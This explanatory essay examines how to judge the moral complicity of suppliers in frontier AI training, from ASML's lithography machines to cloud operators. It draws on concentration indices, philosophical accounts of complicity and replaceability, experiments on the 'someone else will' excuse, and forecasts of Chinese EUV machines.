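# How to judge the moral responsibility of AI compute suppliers, from lithography to cloud

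## The companies that supply computing power for frontier AI

The most capable AI models of their time, called frontier models, are produced by training runs, which are long computations on many chips at once that turn data into a working model. A company that decides to carry out such a run is a lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are labs in this sense, whatever else they sell. None of them makes everything it needs. Other companies, called suppliers, provide chips, memory, buildings, electricity and often the computing service itself, and some have few or no rivals.

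People have long asked whether arms makers and banks share responsibility for what their customers do. The same question applies to suppliers of AI hardware, and the answer depends a good deal on what each company in the supply chain does.

### From the lithography machine to the training run

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, and most labs train on accelerators from the American company Nvidia. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces the supply chain behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and one of ChatGPT's accelerators can serve as the example.

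The supply chain begins in the Netherlands, where ASML builds extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns, and sells them to chipmakers. ASML's two main rivals in lithography, Nikon and Canon, have no working EUV technology, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025).

The chipmaker in this case is TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the processors on silicon wafers. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology.

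A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM and sell it to accelerator designers such as Nvidia. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working unit, using a process called CoWoS. Packaging used to be an afterthought in chipmaking, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists bandwidth, power use and the yield of usable units among the things that now depend on it.

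Nvidia sells finished accelerators, along with the software that makes them usable, to companies that run data centers. Data-center developers put up the buildings, and electric utilities sell the large amounts of power they need. The OECD cites an estimate that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took 50 gigawatt-hours. Cloud operators fill the buildings with accelerators and rent out computing time on them. Microsoft was the operator for ChatGPT and built the original system specifically for OpenAI. The largest cloud operators, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Google also trains its own models in its own data centers, so the supplier and the lab can be the same company.

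Only at the end does a lab choose what to train, on how many chips, and when to start.

The steps also differ in how much of their output goes to AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *AI chip components documentation* that in 2025 the four leading accelerator designers took over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. HBM suppliers therefore now sell mainly to AI, while EUV machines mostly print chips for other uses.

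### How concentrated each step is

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single seller scores 100², or 10,000, the maximum. Four equal sellers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is often easier to picture. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

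The economist Akimitsu put most of the chain on this one scale in *Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2026 working paper. The table runs from upstream, furthest from the lab's decision, to downstream, and sets Akimitsu's figures beside the OECD's coarser ones from 2025.

| Step | Leading share (Akimitsu) | HHI (Akimitsu) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | one company over 80% |
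| Fabrication of leading-edge chips | 92% (Taiwan, all companies) | none given | one company over 80% (TSMC) |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 | top three over 60% |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | none given |
| Accelerators | 86% (one company) | none given | one company over 80% (Nvidia, GPUs only) |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | top three over 60% |

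The cloud market is about as concentrated by this measure as one with seven equal companies, and the HBM market as one with 2.4. Three companies with shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly the HBM score. Power has no row because market share isn't the obstacle there. A typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, which Akimitsu treats as the real constraint.

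The two sources agree wherever they overlap, but the OECD's thresholds are too coarse to confirm any particular index, and the OECD did not define markets the way a competition authority would. Cloud shares also depend on who is counting and when. A later OECD brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), cites 74 percent for the top three in 2023. The packaging score deserves the most caution because it rests on one market researcher's estimate for a process that is TSMC's own, and the OECD has no share to compare it with. The score is also just 90 squared, which leaves out whatever the remaining tenth would add. ASML's 10,000 follows directly from its being the only seller.

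Concentration does not rise smoothly along the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) scores well below packaging, while Nvidia, only a step or two from the lab, would score at least 7,400 if its 86 percent market share were squared in the same way. Market share is also at best a rough guide to dependence, since rival products can share a supplier. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all run on the same company's cloud or accelerators.

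Suppliers further upstream are generally harder to replace but also further from the decision to train a model, which makes blame hard to assign. A lab that falls out with its cloud operator can look for another, while ASML has no substitute. But after ASML makes a sale, TSMC, Nvidia, a cloud operator and a lab must each make their own decisions before a training run starts. If being irreplaceable adds to responsibility and being remote reduces it, the most important suppliers are more responsible on one count and less on the other.

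### Whether there is a wrong to be complicit in

To draw a moral conclusion from this, a critic of suppliers needs to assume that training frontier models imposes a risk of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it, and that imposing such a risk is wrong. On this view, the wrong is done as soon as the risk exists, even if the catastrophe never happens.

Many people would reject the premise. Some think the risk is too small to matter. Others accept that it is real but deny that it wrongs anyone. Drivers, airlines and chemical plants also expose strangers to danger without asking each of them, and most people accept this when the benefits are large and the precautions decent. They can also argue that delay harms people, such as patients who would have had a treatment sooner. One reply is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a traffic accident, might not be limited in size, and that ordinary dangers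 come with insurance, courts and public rules that people have had some say in.

The dispute is about how large the risk is and whether benefits can substitute for consent, and facts about supply chains can't settle either question. If the critics of the premise are right, labs do no wrong by training frontier models, and suppliers have nothing to be complicit in. Any judgment of how much responsibility a supplier bears is therefore conditional on frontier training being wrongful.

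### Lepora and Goodin on complicity

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives the fullest account of how to grade it, and was written with cases in mind such as aid agencies working in refugee camps controlled by genocidal militias. An accomplice need not want the wrong to happen. For Lepora and Goodin, it is enough that the accomplice knew, or could and should have known, that the act might contribute to it. People who carry out the wrong together are co-principals, which is worse than being accomplices, and a company that trains frontier models in its own data centers is a co-principal.

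How much blame an accomplice deserves depends, for Lepora and Goodin, on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for the contributing act, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A web summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes this as a formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the wrong, CF the contribution and SP the shared purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, and Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decision, but the way its parts combine matters. RF appears in both terms, so CB is zero when RF is zero, as it is if the accomplice was coerced or could not have known about the contribution or its wrongness. SP only adds to the blame, so a chip company that cares only about revenue can still be to blame.

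Multiplying by BF also means that if BF is enormous, even a tiny contribution yields a lot of blame, and the electrician who wired the data center starts to look like a serious wrongdoer. BF stands for the badness of imposing a risk, which is less than that of the catastrophe itself, but this reduces the problem without removing it.

Most of the difficulty about suppliers sits inside CF. A contribution is essential, in Lepora and Goodin's terms, if the wrong could not happen without it on any of the routes by which it might happen. Few contributions pass that test, so they add a graded measure, centrality. List the possible routes to the wrong, weight each by its probability, and ask what proportion of the total runs through the act in question:

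centrality = (probability of the routes that need the act) ÷ (probability of all the routes)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run will use Nvidia's accelerators with probability 0.6, Google's with probability 0.3, and otherwise older chips that need no EUV printing. Nvidia's contribution then has a centrality of 0.6. ASML's has 0.9, because Google's accelerators need EUV machines as well. (The size of the contribution counts too, beside this probability.)

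Proximity, a separate factor, is an act's place in the causal chain. The more "chance and choice nodes" still to come, the less responsibility the act carries. At least four companies still have choices to make after ASML acts, but only one does after a cloud operator rents to a lab. An act can make up for some of this remoteness if it is irreversible and locks in what follows. But Lepora and Goodin don't say how to weigh centrality against proximity, so their framework identifies the puzzle about ASML without solving it.

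They insist on judging contributions by what one could reasonably expect at the time. In their example, a back-up assassin stands ready in case the first one's gun jams. The gun works, so the back-up's shot makes no difference, but beforehand it might have been decisive. They argue that "morality by its nature is supposed to be action guiding", so people must be able to apply it before they know how things turn out. For frontier AI this is close to a practical necessity. Suppliers deciding what to sell this year can't use a test that has to wait for the catastrophe, and such a test would clear every reckless supplier who happened to be lucky.

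The resulting blame is also only *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the act but doesn't settle whether the act was right on balance, since helping a wrongdoer may still be the best option available.

### Blame for the past and duties for the future

Whether a supplier is to blame for a past sale depends on what it knew at the time, and the answer does not settle what it should do about next year's orders. A memory maker that had no reason to think about AI risk in 2018 bears no blame for what it sold that year, but it may well have duties now that it knows more. Another company may deserve blame for a past sale but no longer have any way to influence what the buyer does.

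The United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* similarly distinguish between preventing or mitigating harms that might still happen and helping to remedy those a company has caused or contributed to. Principle 19 makes a company's forward-looking duty depend partly on its leverage, which the official commentary defines as "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever causes the harm. A company should use any leverage it has. If it has none, it should try to gain some, for instance by acting together with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. Such expectations also apply to suppliers of computing power. The OECD has since published *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, addresses companies including hardware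 manufacturers and cloud and compute providers.

An irreplaceable supplier does not necessarily have much leverage over AI labs. ASML is extremely hard to replace, but it sells to chipmakers, so any pressure it put on a lab would have to pass through TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud operator. Akimitsu's analysis of chokepoints also implies that raising the price of an input barely affects the buyer if the input is a small share of the final cost, whereas withholding it stops production. Some upstream suppliers may therefore have little leverage beyond the power to refuse sales or attach conditions to them.

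### The order of assessment

An assessment of a supplier starts with replaceability, meaning whether another company could have filled the role, how soon, and whether buyers already expect a substitute later. If the training run would have gone ahead anyway, the supplier's contribution was small. The second test is distance, which depends mainly on the free choices other people make between the sale and the run. Knowledge comes third, even though a lack of it can be enough to clear a supplier, because what a company should have found out depends partly on how important its product is to the run and how close it is to the lab. The supplier may then answer that it only makes a component, that it serves all customers alike, or that export law already decides who may buy. After applying these tests to each company, from ASML to the cloud operators, one can ask how to divide responsibility among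 several suppliers when the run needed all of them.

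## Testing whether a supplier could be replaced

Testing whether a supplier could be replaced requires a thought experiment. The assessor specifies as exactly as possible who supplied what, to whom, and when. They then imagine the world without that contribution but otherwise unchanged, and ask who might have stepped in, how likely each substitute was to do so in time, and how well it would have done the job.

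Suppose a lab orders 100,000 accelerators and the designer cancels. A second designer could deliver 40,000 comparable chips within the year. A third makes a chip that the lab's software can't use without months of rewriting. The lab would still train a model, but a smaller or later one, so it could replace the supplier partly, which is probably the usual answer for chips. (A substitute that arrives only years later raises problems of its own.)

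Lepora and Goodin call a contribution essential if the outcome needs it on every nearby path. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of someone who smuggles a sniper's rifle past security to an assassin. A contribution is potentially essential if the outcome needs it on only some paths, like that of a back-up assassin who is needed only if the first one fails. EUV machines look essential to any run on the newest chips. A particular cloud operator's data center is more likely to be only potentially essential, because the lab needs it only if the other operators are full.

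The test's result depends on which possible worlds the person applying it counts as "nearby". A world in which Nikon mastered EUV lithography years ago is possible, but it is too far from the actual one to help ASML argue that it could be replaced. A supplier that wants to seem replaceable has a reason to count worlds that are too distant.

### The company and the single sale

If ASML had refused to ship one EUV machine, TSMC would have used the machines it had or waited for the next one, and no training run would have failed. The same is true of each of the other machines, considered on its own. ASML could therefore defend every sale this way, even though no lab could train on leading-edge chips if ASML had made none of those sales.

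The problem with this defense is that ASML's missing machine would be replaced by another ASML machine. A replacement should count only if it comes from another company, and no other company makes EUV machines. So a company can be essential even if none of its individual sales is.

In his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover explained why small contributions still matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

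Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. Where harm comes in degrees, each act counts for its fraction of the total, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. He contrasts such cases with elections, where the result changes at one exact vote and a vote far from that point may change nothing. Computing power mostly comes in degrees, since fewer chips mean a smaller model or a longer training run. If a lab needed a minimum number of chips before a run was worth starting, the case would be more like an election.

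The principle isn't needed for ASML, because one company makes all the sales, like a single bandit who goes round the table taking beans one at a time. It therefore makes sense to assess a company's policy of selling. A single sale deserves separate assessment when the company decides it on its own merits, for instance a very large order for one named lab.

### A formula for replaceability

The psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, put the idea into a formula. Let p₁ be the probability that the first possible replacement would have stepped in, p₂ the same for the second, and so on up to pₙ:

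replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one candidate fails to step in. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all the candidates fail, and subtracting that from one gives the chance that at least one steps in.

| Possible replacements | Chance that all fail | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Two, each with p = 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.51 |
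| Three, each with p = 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 0.992 |

For a supplier, p is the probability that a rival can make the product, has spare capacity, is willing to sell, and can deliver in time. Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, but the formula is still useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on them.

The formula makes two assumptions that fit villages of craftspeople (the setting of Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments) better than chips. One is that the candidates are independent, which is what multiplying the brackets requires. Suppose that the three rivals in the last row all use the same packaging plant, that the plant has room with probability 0.8, and that any of them would deliver if it did. Replaceability is then 0.8 instead of 0.992, so the chance that nobody steps in is 25 times as high as the formula gives. This is a realistic worry because rival accelerator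 designers do share a foundry.

The formula also treats any replacement as complete. Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge that in real cases the quality of the substitute's work would matter. A rough correction is to multiply the formula's result by the share of the work the substitute could do. If two rivals each have p = 0.3 and either could provide 70 percent of the computing power, the expected share replaced is 0.51 × 0.7, or about 0.36.

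### Whether people judge responsibility this way

Wu and Gerstenberg tested the formula in three experiments with 100 people each. Half of each group judged craftspeople, and the other half judged gears in a machine with the same structure. In the craft version, a village builds a ship, which takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw who had helped and how many others of each trade the village had, then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible each helper was for the finished ship.

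The first experiment varied the number of possible replacements from none to three. The second also varied how busy the replacements were, and the third how busy the actual helper had been. Wu and Gerstenberg compared their model with other models, including a simple one in which everyone who helps is equally responsible. The table gives the results for human helpers. The last column shows how much lower the fitted model's rating is for someone whom others would certainly have replaced than for someone irreplaceable.

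| Experiment | Correlation with average ratings | Participants whom the model described best | Drop in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of replacements | 0.99 | 32 of 50 | 28 points |
| 2. Their availability too | 0.91 | 26 of 50 | 13 points |
| 3. The helper's availability too | 0.92 | 30 of 50 | 16 points |

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that best fitted the ratings. They also note that a cruder rule, in which responsibility falls as the group grows, would predict much the same pattern. The second experiment is the better test because it can distinguish between the two explanations. The number of people was the same in both cases, but a helper with four readily available replacements scored 63.3, while one with four busy replacements scored 69.5.

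The last column matters more for suppliers. In the first experiment, the fitted rating falls from about 88 for an irreplaceable helper to about 60 for a fully replaceable one. That is still far above zero, and a large minority of participants didn't lower their ratings for replaceability at all. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so all three helpers shared the credit equally, however many others were available.

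Wu and Gerstenberg tested only judgments of credit, since every ship in their study got built. Their model also concerns causal responsibility, which leaves out intentions and character. They expect blame for bad outcomes to follow the same pattern, but they didn't test this, and they cite research in which people judge blame more harshly than praise. Even a perfect model of how people assign blame would not show whether they are right to assign it that way.

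### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppliers of harmful goods often make the replacement argument themselves. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries with fewer scruples would soon take Britain's place.

Glover took the argument seriously. His example is a scientist who thinks it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons but accepts a job doing so because an equally able person would otherwise take it. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the scientist, since an honest description of the act includes that somebody else would do it anyway. Glover judges acts by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that he accepts that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference.

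But Glover thinks people claim this far too easily. The scientist who refuses could do something useful instead. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Small refusals sometimes set off larger ones, which Glover calls a spiral, though he admits that nobody can say where one will start. He also concedes that these side effects may be small for an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other offers. He says it would be different for someone people notice, like Bertrand Russell. A large chip company is surely closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's.

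Some people would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires such people but thinks they can be wrong, because others may suffer as a result of their refusal. If Johnson was right that the replacements would be worse, a refusal would do harm, but his claim needs evidence about the actual rivals.

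Another reply comes from cases where two or more causes act at once and each is sufficient. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) mentions the firing squad. One bullet is enough to kill the prisoner, so each soldier can truthfully say that the prisoner would have died even if that soldier had not fired. If this cleared one soldier, it would clear all of them, and nobody would be responsible for the death.

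The soldiers all fired, whereas a supplier's rivals only stood ready to sell. This difference hardly helps the supplier, because it means that the supplier alone made the sale. Labs can make the replacement argument too, since each can point to others that would train a similar model. If the argument removed all responsibility, frontier training could be a serious wrong for which nobody was to blame. So being replaceable can reduce a supplier's responsibility but can't remove it. How much remains is harder to say, though Kaiserman's assassin cases and Chockler and Halpern's measure bear on that when several suppliers are all necessary.

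### What the excuse does to behavior

Economists have tested how people behave when they can use the excuse. Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), which started this line of research, had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for 10 euros or less. In a two-person market, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that market, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, as were 76 percent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers.

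Repetition explains this result, which many writers have taken as proof that markets wear down morals by letting traders think someone else will trade if they don't. The people deciding alone chose once, while the traders played ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) repeated the comparison with a donation for a leprosy patient's surgery in place of the mouse and found a similar gap, with 41.2 percent for people deciding alone and 74.5 percent for traders. When both groups chose only once, the gap vanished (41.2 against 41.8 percent), and when both had ten rounds, it was too small to be statistically significant.

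These markets are also limited as evidence because, as Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman point out in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, each trader could exchange only one unit. A refusal therefore often did reduce the total number of trades, and the excuse that refusing makes no difference was mostly false. They built three markets that differed in how many units each trader could exchange. Each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines, and they measured how many people tried to make even the trades that earned them almost nothing. Where each trader could handle one unit, 16 percent did. Where everyone could handle three, in a market scaled up to match, 32 percent did. Where any one trader could serve the entire market, so that no refusal could stop a trade, 83 percent did. Participants thought the trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but they did it more when they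 could tell themselves that their own trades made no difference.

Falk and colleagues tested the excuse without a market. About half of the 252 students decided alone whether to take money and let one mouse die. The others decided in groups of eight, and if one member chose the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Of the students deciding alone, 46.0 percent chose the money, compared with 58.6 percent of those in groups. The effect is modest, but all the groups' mice died. The students who thought their own choice least likely to matter were the most likely to take the money.

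A group whose members all refused would have saved its mice. The excuse was partly self-fulfilling, because each person who relied on it made it truer for the rest. Something similar may happen among suppliers. If three memory makers each sell because they expect the other two to, p is high for all of them partly because they share that expectation. A supplier that uses the argument should therefore have some evidence about its rivals beyond the assumption that they reason the same way.

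Social norms may limit the use of the replacement excuse, though the evidence is mixed. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm clearly marked the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to use it when no norm existed. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) is more cautious, concluding only that the data are consistent with such a limit. The traders studied by Ziegler and colleagues knew that others would disapprove and traded anyway. No settled norm condemns selling chips to AI labs, so suppliers would probably find the excuse easy to use.

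None of this shows that being replaceable is a good excuse. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, later said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, "but that doesn't excuse it."

### Blame, power and duty

If a supplier is less responsible when others could replace it, it should be more responsible when no one could. It is less clear whether an irreplaceable supplier is more to blame for the wrong, or only has more power to stop it and so a greater duty to do so.

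Suppose two companies make the same memory chips and know the same things about the lab that uses them. A fire then destroys the second company's factory, making the first company irreplaceable even though it has done nothing new. It would be odd to say that the fire made the first company's character or past shipments worse. But its refusal to supply chips could now stop a training run, which wasn't true before the fire.

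In Lepora and Goodin's formula, blame depends on knowledge as well as on the size of the contribution, so the fire alone doesn't make the company more blameworthy. The company's power grows immediately, and its duty grows as soon as it learns, or should have learned, what has happened. Its blame grows only if it then carries on as before, because from that point it is knowingly supplying something that the run can't do without.

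There is some evidence that people treat power as a reason for responsibility in itself. In *Responsibility for influencing others*, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu described votes in which some members could see how another had voted. Participants rated the visible voters' responsibility at 8.34 out of 10 if those voters knew that others were watching and 7.90 if they didn't, against 7.57 for members who voted independently. Whether the watchers followed the visible voter's lead made no clear difference, so people seem to have judged the influence someone had more than its results. In a later experiment with mentors who advised other voters, ratings didn't depend on whether the proposal passed or failed, but a failed proposal isn't much of a harm. Influence over voters also differs from control over a scarce input, so this evidence is only indirect.

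A replaceable supplier that knew exactly what it was helping with may also deserve some blame, even though its refusal would have achieved very little.

### Why market share is a poor guide

Whether a supplier could be replaced depends mostly on whether other companies have the spare capacity and willingness to take over its sales if it withdrew, and on how long they would need. A large market share doesn't prove that a supplier is irreplaceable, though people commonly read it that way, because it only measures past sales.

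How easily a supplier can be replaced depends on its rivals' spare capacity, so a small supplier can be harder to replace than a market leader. In one invented market of 100 units, the leader sells 80 and its rivals sell 20, but the rivals have idle factories that could raise their output to 90. If the leader withdraws, buyers are short of 10 units. In a second invented market of the same size, a small company sells 20 units and its rivals are already producing all they can. If the small company withdraws, buyers are short of 20 units. Spare capacity also mattered in Ziegler and colleagues' markets, where a refusal was pointless because any other trader could serve everyone.

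Lepora and Goodin's centrality can be misread in a similar way. It measures how likely a lab is to take a route, while the replacement test is about what the lab would do if somebody closed it. In the earlier example, Nvidia's centrality was 0.6. But suppose Nvidia refused to sell to a lab that had planned to use its accelerators. If the lab could switch to Google's nine times out of ten, the refusal would stop the run only one time in ten.

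A market share of 100 percent is a better sign that a supplier can't be replaced, since it at least means that no rival is selling now. Even then, the market may be defined too narrowly, because buyers might be able to use a different product for the same purpose. For suppliers with a smaller share, the more useful figure is how much more their rivals could deliver within the time the lab has. That figure is much harder to find than market share, which is probably why people use market share instead.

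## Allowing for substitutes that are expected later

The replaceability formula gives the chance that another company steps in, but that chance depends on how long one is prepared to wait. A rival with nothing to sell this year may have a good product in six. To allow for this, an assessor can ask how long a refusal would delay the outcome and average over the possible answers:

expected delay = p₁ × t₁ + p₂ × t₂ + … + pₙ × tₙ

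Each t is a possible waiting time in years, and each p is its probability. Since nobody can forecast indefinitely, the assessor picks a period, say ten years, and counts any longer wait as ten years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a substitute arrives after three years with probability 0.25, after six with probability 0.5, and otherwise not within the period:

0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25 years

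The true average would be longer, because the last term counts "never" as ten years. A lab that loses its cloud contract and finds another operator in three months is delayed by only 0.25 years. Both suppliers look replaceable over a long enough period, but the other supplier's refusal delays the outcome 25 times as long as the cloud operator's.

The assessor has to say which outcome is delayed. If ASML stopped selling, the EUV machines already in factories would keep printing chips as long as someone maintained them, so the growth of computing power would slow well before any training run failed. It also matters whether the outcome is a training run by one particular lab or by anyone. A Chinese EUV machine might help a Chinese lab years before TSMC could buy one, if it ever could.

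### What a coming substitute does to responsibility

A supplier that expects to have a rival in six years might argue that it is less responsible because it only brings the outcome forward by six years. That is reasonable as a claim about the size of its contribution, but the value of a delay depends on the kind of danger. If frontier training is dangerous for every year it continues, a delay removes some of the danger. At an invented risk of 1 percent a year, 6.25 years without training would avoid about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. If the danger comes all at once, when somebody first trains a sufficiently capable model, a delay only postpones it, though people still gain the years in between. "Only bringing it forward" is also a weak excuse for grave harms, because a poisoner too only brings forward a death that would have come anyway.

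One can also hold that a future substitute does not change a supplier's responsibility today. A night guard whose shift ends at six is fully responsible for the building until then, however reliable the next guard is. Likewise, a rival that will sell its first machine in 2037 can't fill an order in 2026, so the supplier's duty stays at full strength until the rival is ready. This view seems right about duties but is less convincing about blame, because it treats a supplier with a three-month lead the same as one with a ten-year lead. It also overlooks that a machine sold just before the duty ends may print chips for many years afterward.

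Delay spares people some risk even if nobody uses the extra time, provided each year of training carries its own risk. For danger that comes all at once, delay matters only if somebody would use it, for example to make models safer or to agree on rules. Otherwise the same danger arrives later, and so do the benefits. The supplier can't know in advance whether others will use the time, and its refusal might prompt them to.

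These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the judgment. The expected delay before a substitute arrives measures how much the supplier contributes, and the duty lasts until someone else can take over. Whether anyone would use that delay affects whether refusing to supply is the best choice, which Lepora and Goodin keep separate from blame.

### China's attempt to build an EUV machine

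ASML's most closely watched potential rival is a Chinese state project. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported in December 2025 that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people familiar with the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to Asia Times.

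Most of the public news since then has been announcements. In October 2026 Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, as WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported. The same month a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype of one component of such a machine, the light source. ASML's production machines use hundreds of watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the light source three to five years from mass production.

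Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, was unimpressed by China's claims of EUV progress. He said China had made similar claims a few years earlier about a less advanced lithography machine, and he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

ASML's history shows how long the step from prototype to volume production can take. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, used that history to estimate when Chinese EUV machines might enter large-scale commercial use. The global industry took 23 years to get from a research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's commercial production of 5-nanometer chips with EUV in 2020. (A lower nanometer figure means a newer generation of chip technology.) Counting 23 years from China's 2015 industrial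 plan gives 2038, and counting from 2021, when China's commercial effort became serious, gives 2044. A second method matches the Shenzhen prototype to the test machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML took another 12 to 14 years to reach large-scale commercial use, which suggests 2037–2039 for China.

One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, and AI Futures Project offers these dates as a starting point. China could be faster because it knows which approaches failed, employs former ASML engineers and can use AI in the research. It could be slower because its optics and materials companies have less experience and its chipmakers have been reluctant to test domestic machines in their factories.

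Most other outside estimates are also long. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS analysts, based on patents, expect no viable alternative to EUV within ten years. Most industry experts consulted for The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* in July 2026 thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away, though they conceded that progress had been faster than expected. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also put China a decade behind in chip technology.

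Almost everyone who makes such a forecast has some interest in it.

| Forecast | Who makes it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips by 2028 | Chinese government | Showing that export controls have failed |
| Commercial light source in three to five years | Langdao Silex | Attracting funds |
| No viable EUV alternative within a decade | UBS | Serving clients who invest in chip companies |
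| China a decade behind (said in 2024) | ASML's chief executive | Reassuring shareholders |
| Large-scale commercial use in 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project | No machines to sell, though it writes about AI risk |

The dates also refer to different milestones. A few working chips in 2028 would be an achievement but not a substitute for ASML, because a factory needs machines that print quickly and reliably every day. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this point about rival techniques that are precise but slow. If the longer forecasts are right, ASML's expected delay is the full ten years. A 20 percent chance of a real substitute in 2030 would lower it only to 8.8 years.

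### Advanced chips from older machines

Chinese chipmakers also have an alternative to EUV in deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the previous technology. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. A chipmaker can print finer patterns than the machine could in one pass by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, a technique called multi-patterning.

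*China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Chinese chips that approach the 5-nanometer class but are larger, more often defective and take longer to produce. In June, AI Futures Project judged that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had not yet reached a workable yield at 5 nanometers. Some American experts quoted by The Economist nevertheless think making chips without EUV could give China millions of advanced AI chips.

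Multi-patterning therefore already substitutes in part for EUV. But American Affairs notes that SMIC makes Huawei's most advanced chips by pushing ASML's own DUV machines beyond their intended limits. Under the rule that a replacement counts only if it comes from another company, multi-patterning on these machines does little to make ASML replaceable.

Chinese DUV machines would count as substitutes expected later. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai. It planned about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing, and some critical parts come from Japan, according to Slashdot.

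UBS expects high-volume manufacturing of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years, while AI Futures Project's dates range from 2032 to 2038. The forecasts differ partly because AI Futures Project is predicting large-scale commercial use of machines that can make 7-nanometer chips, and a company could build many immersion machines before any was good enough for that.

### Rival foundries, memory and accelerators

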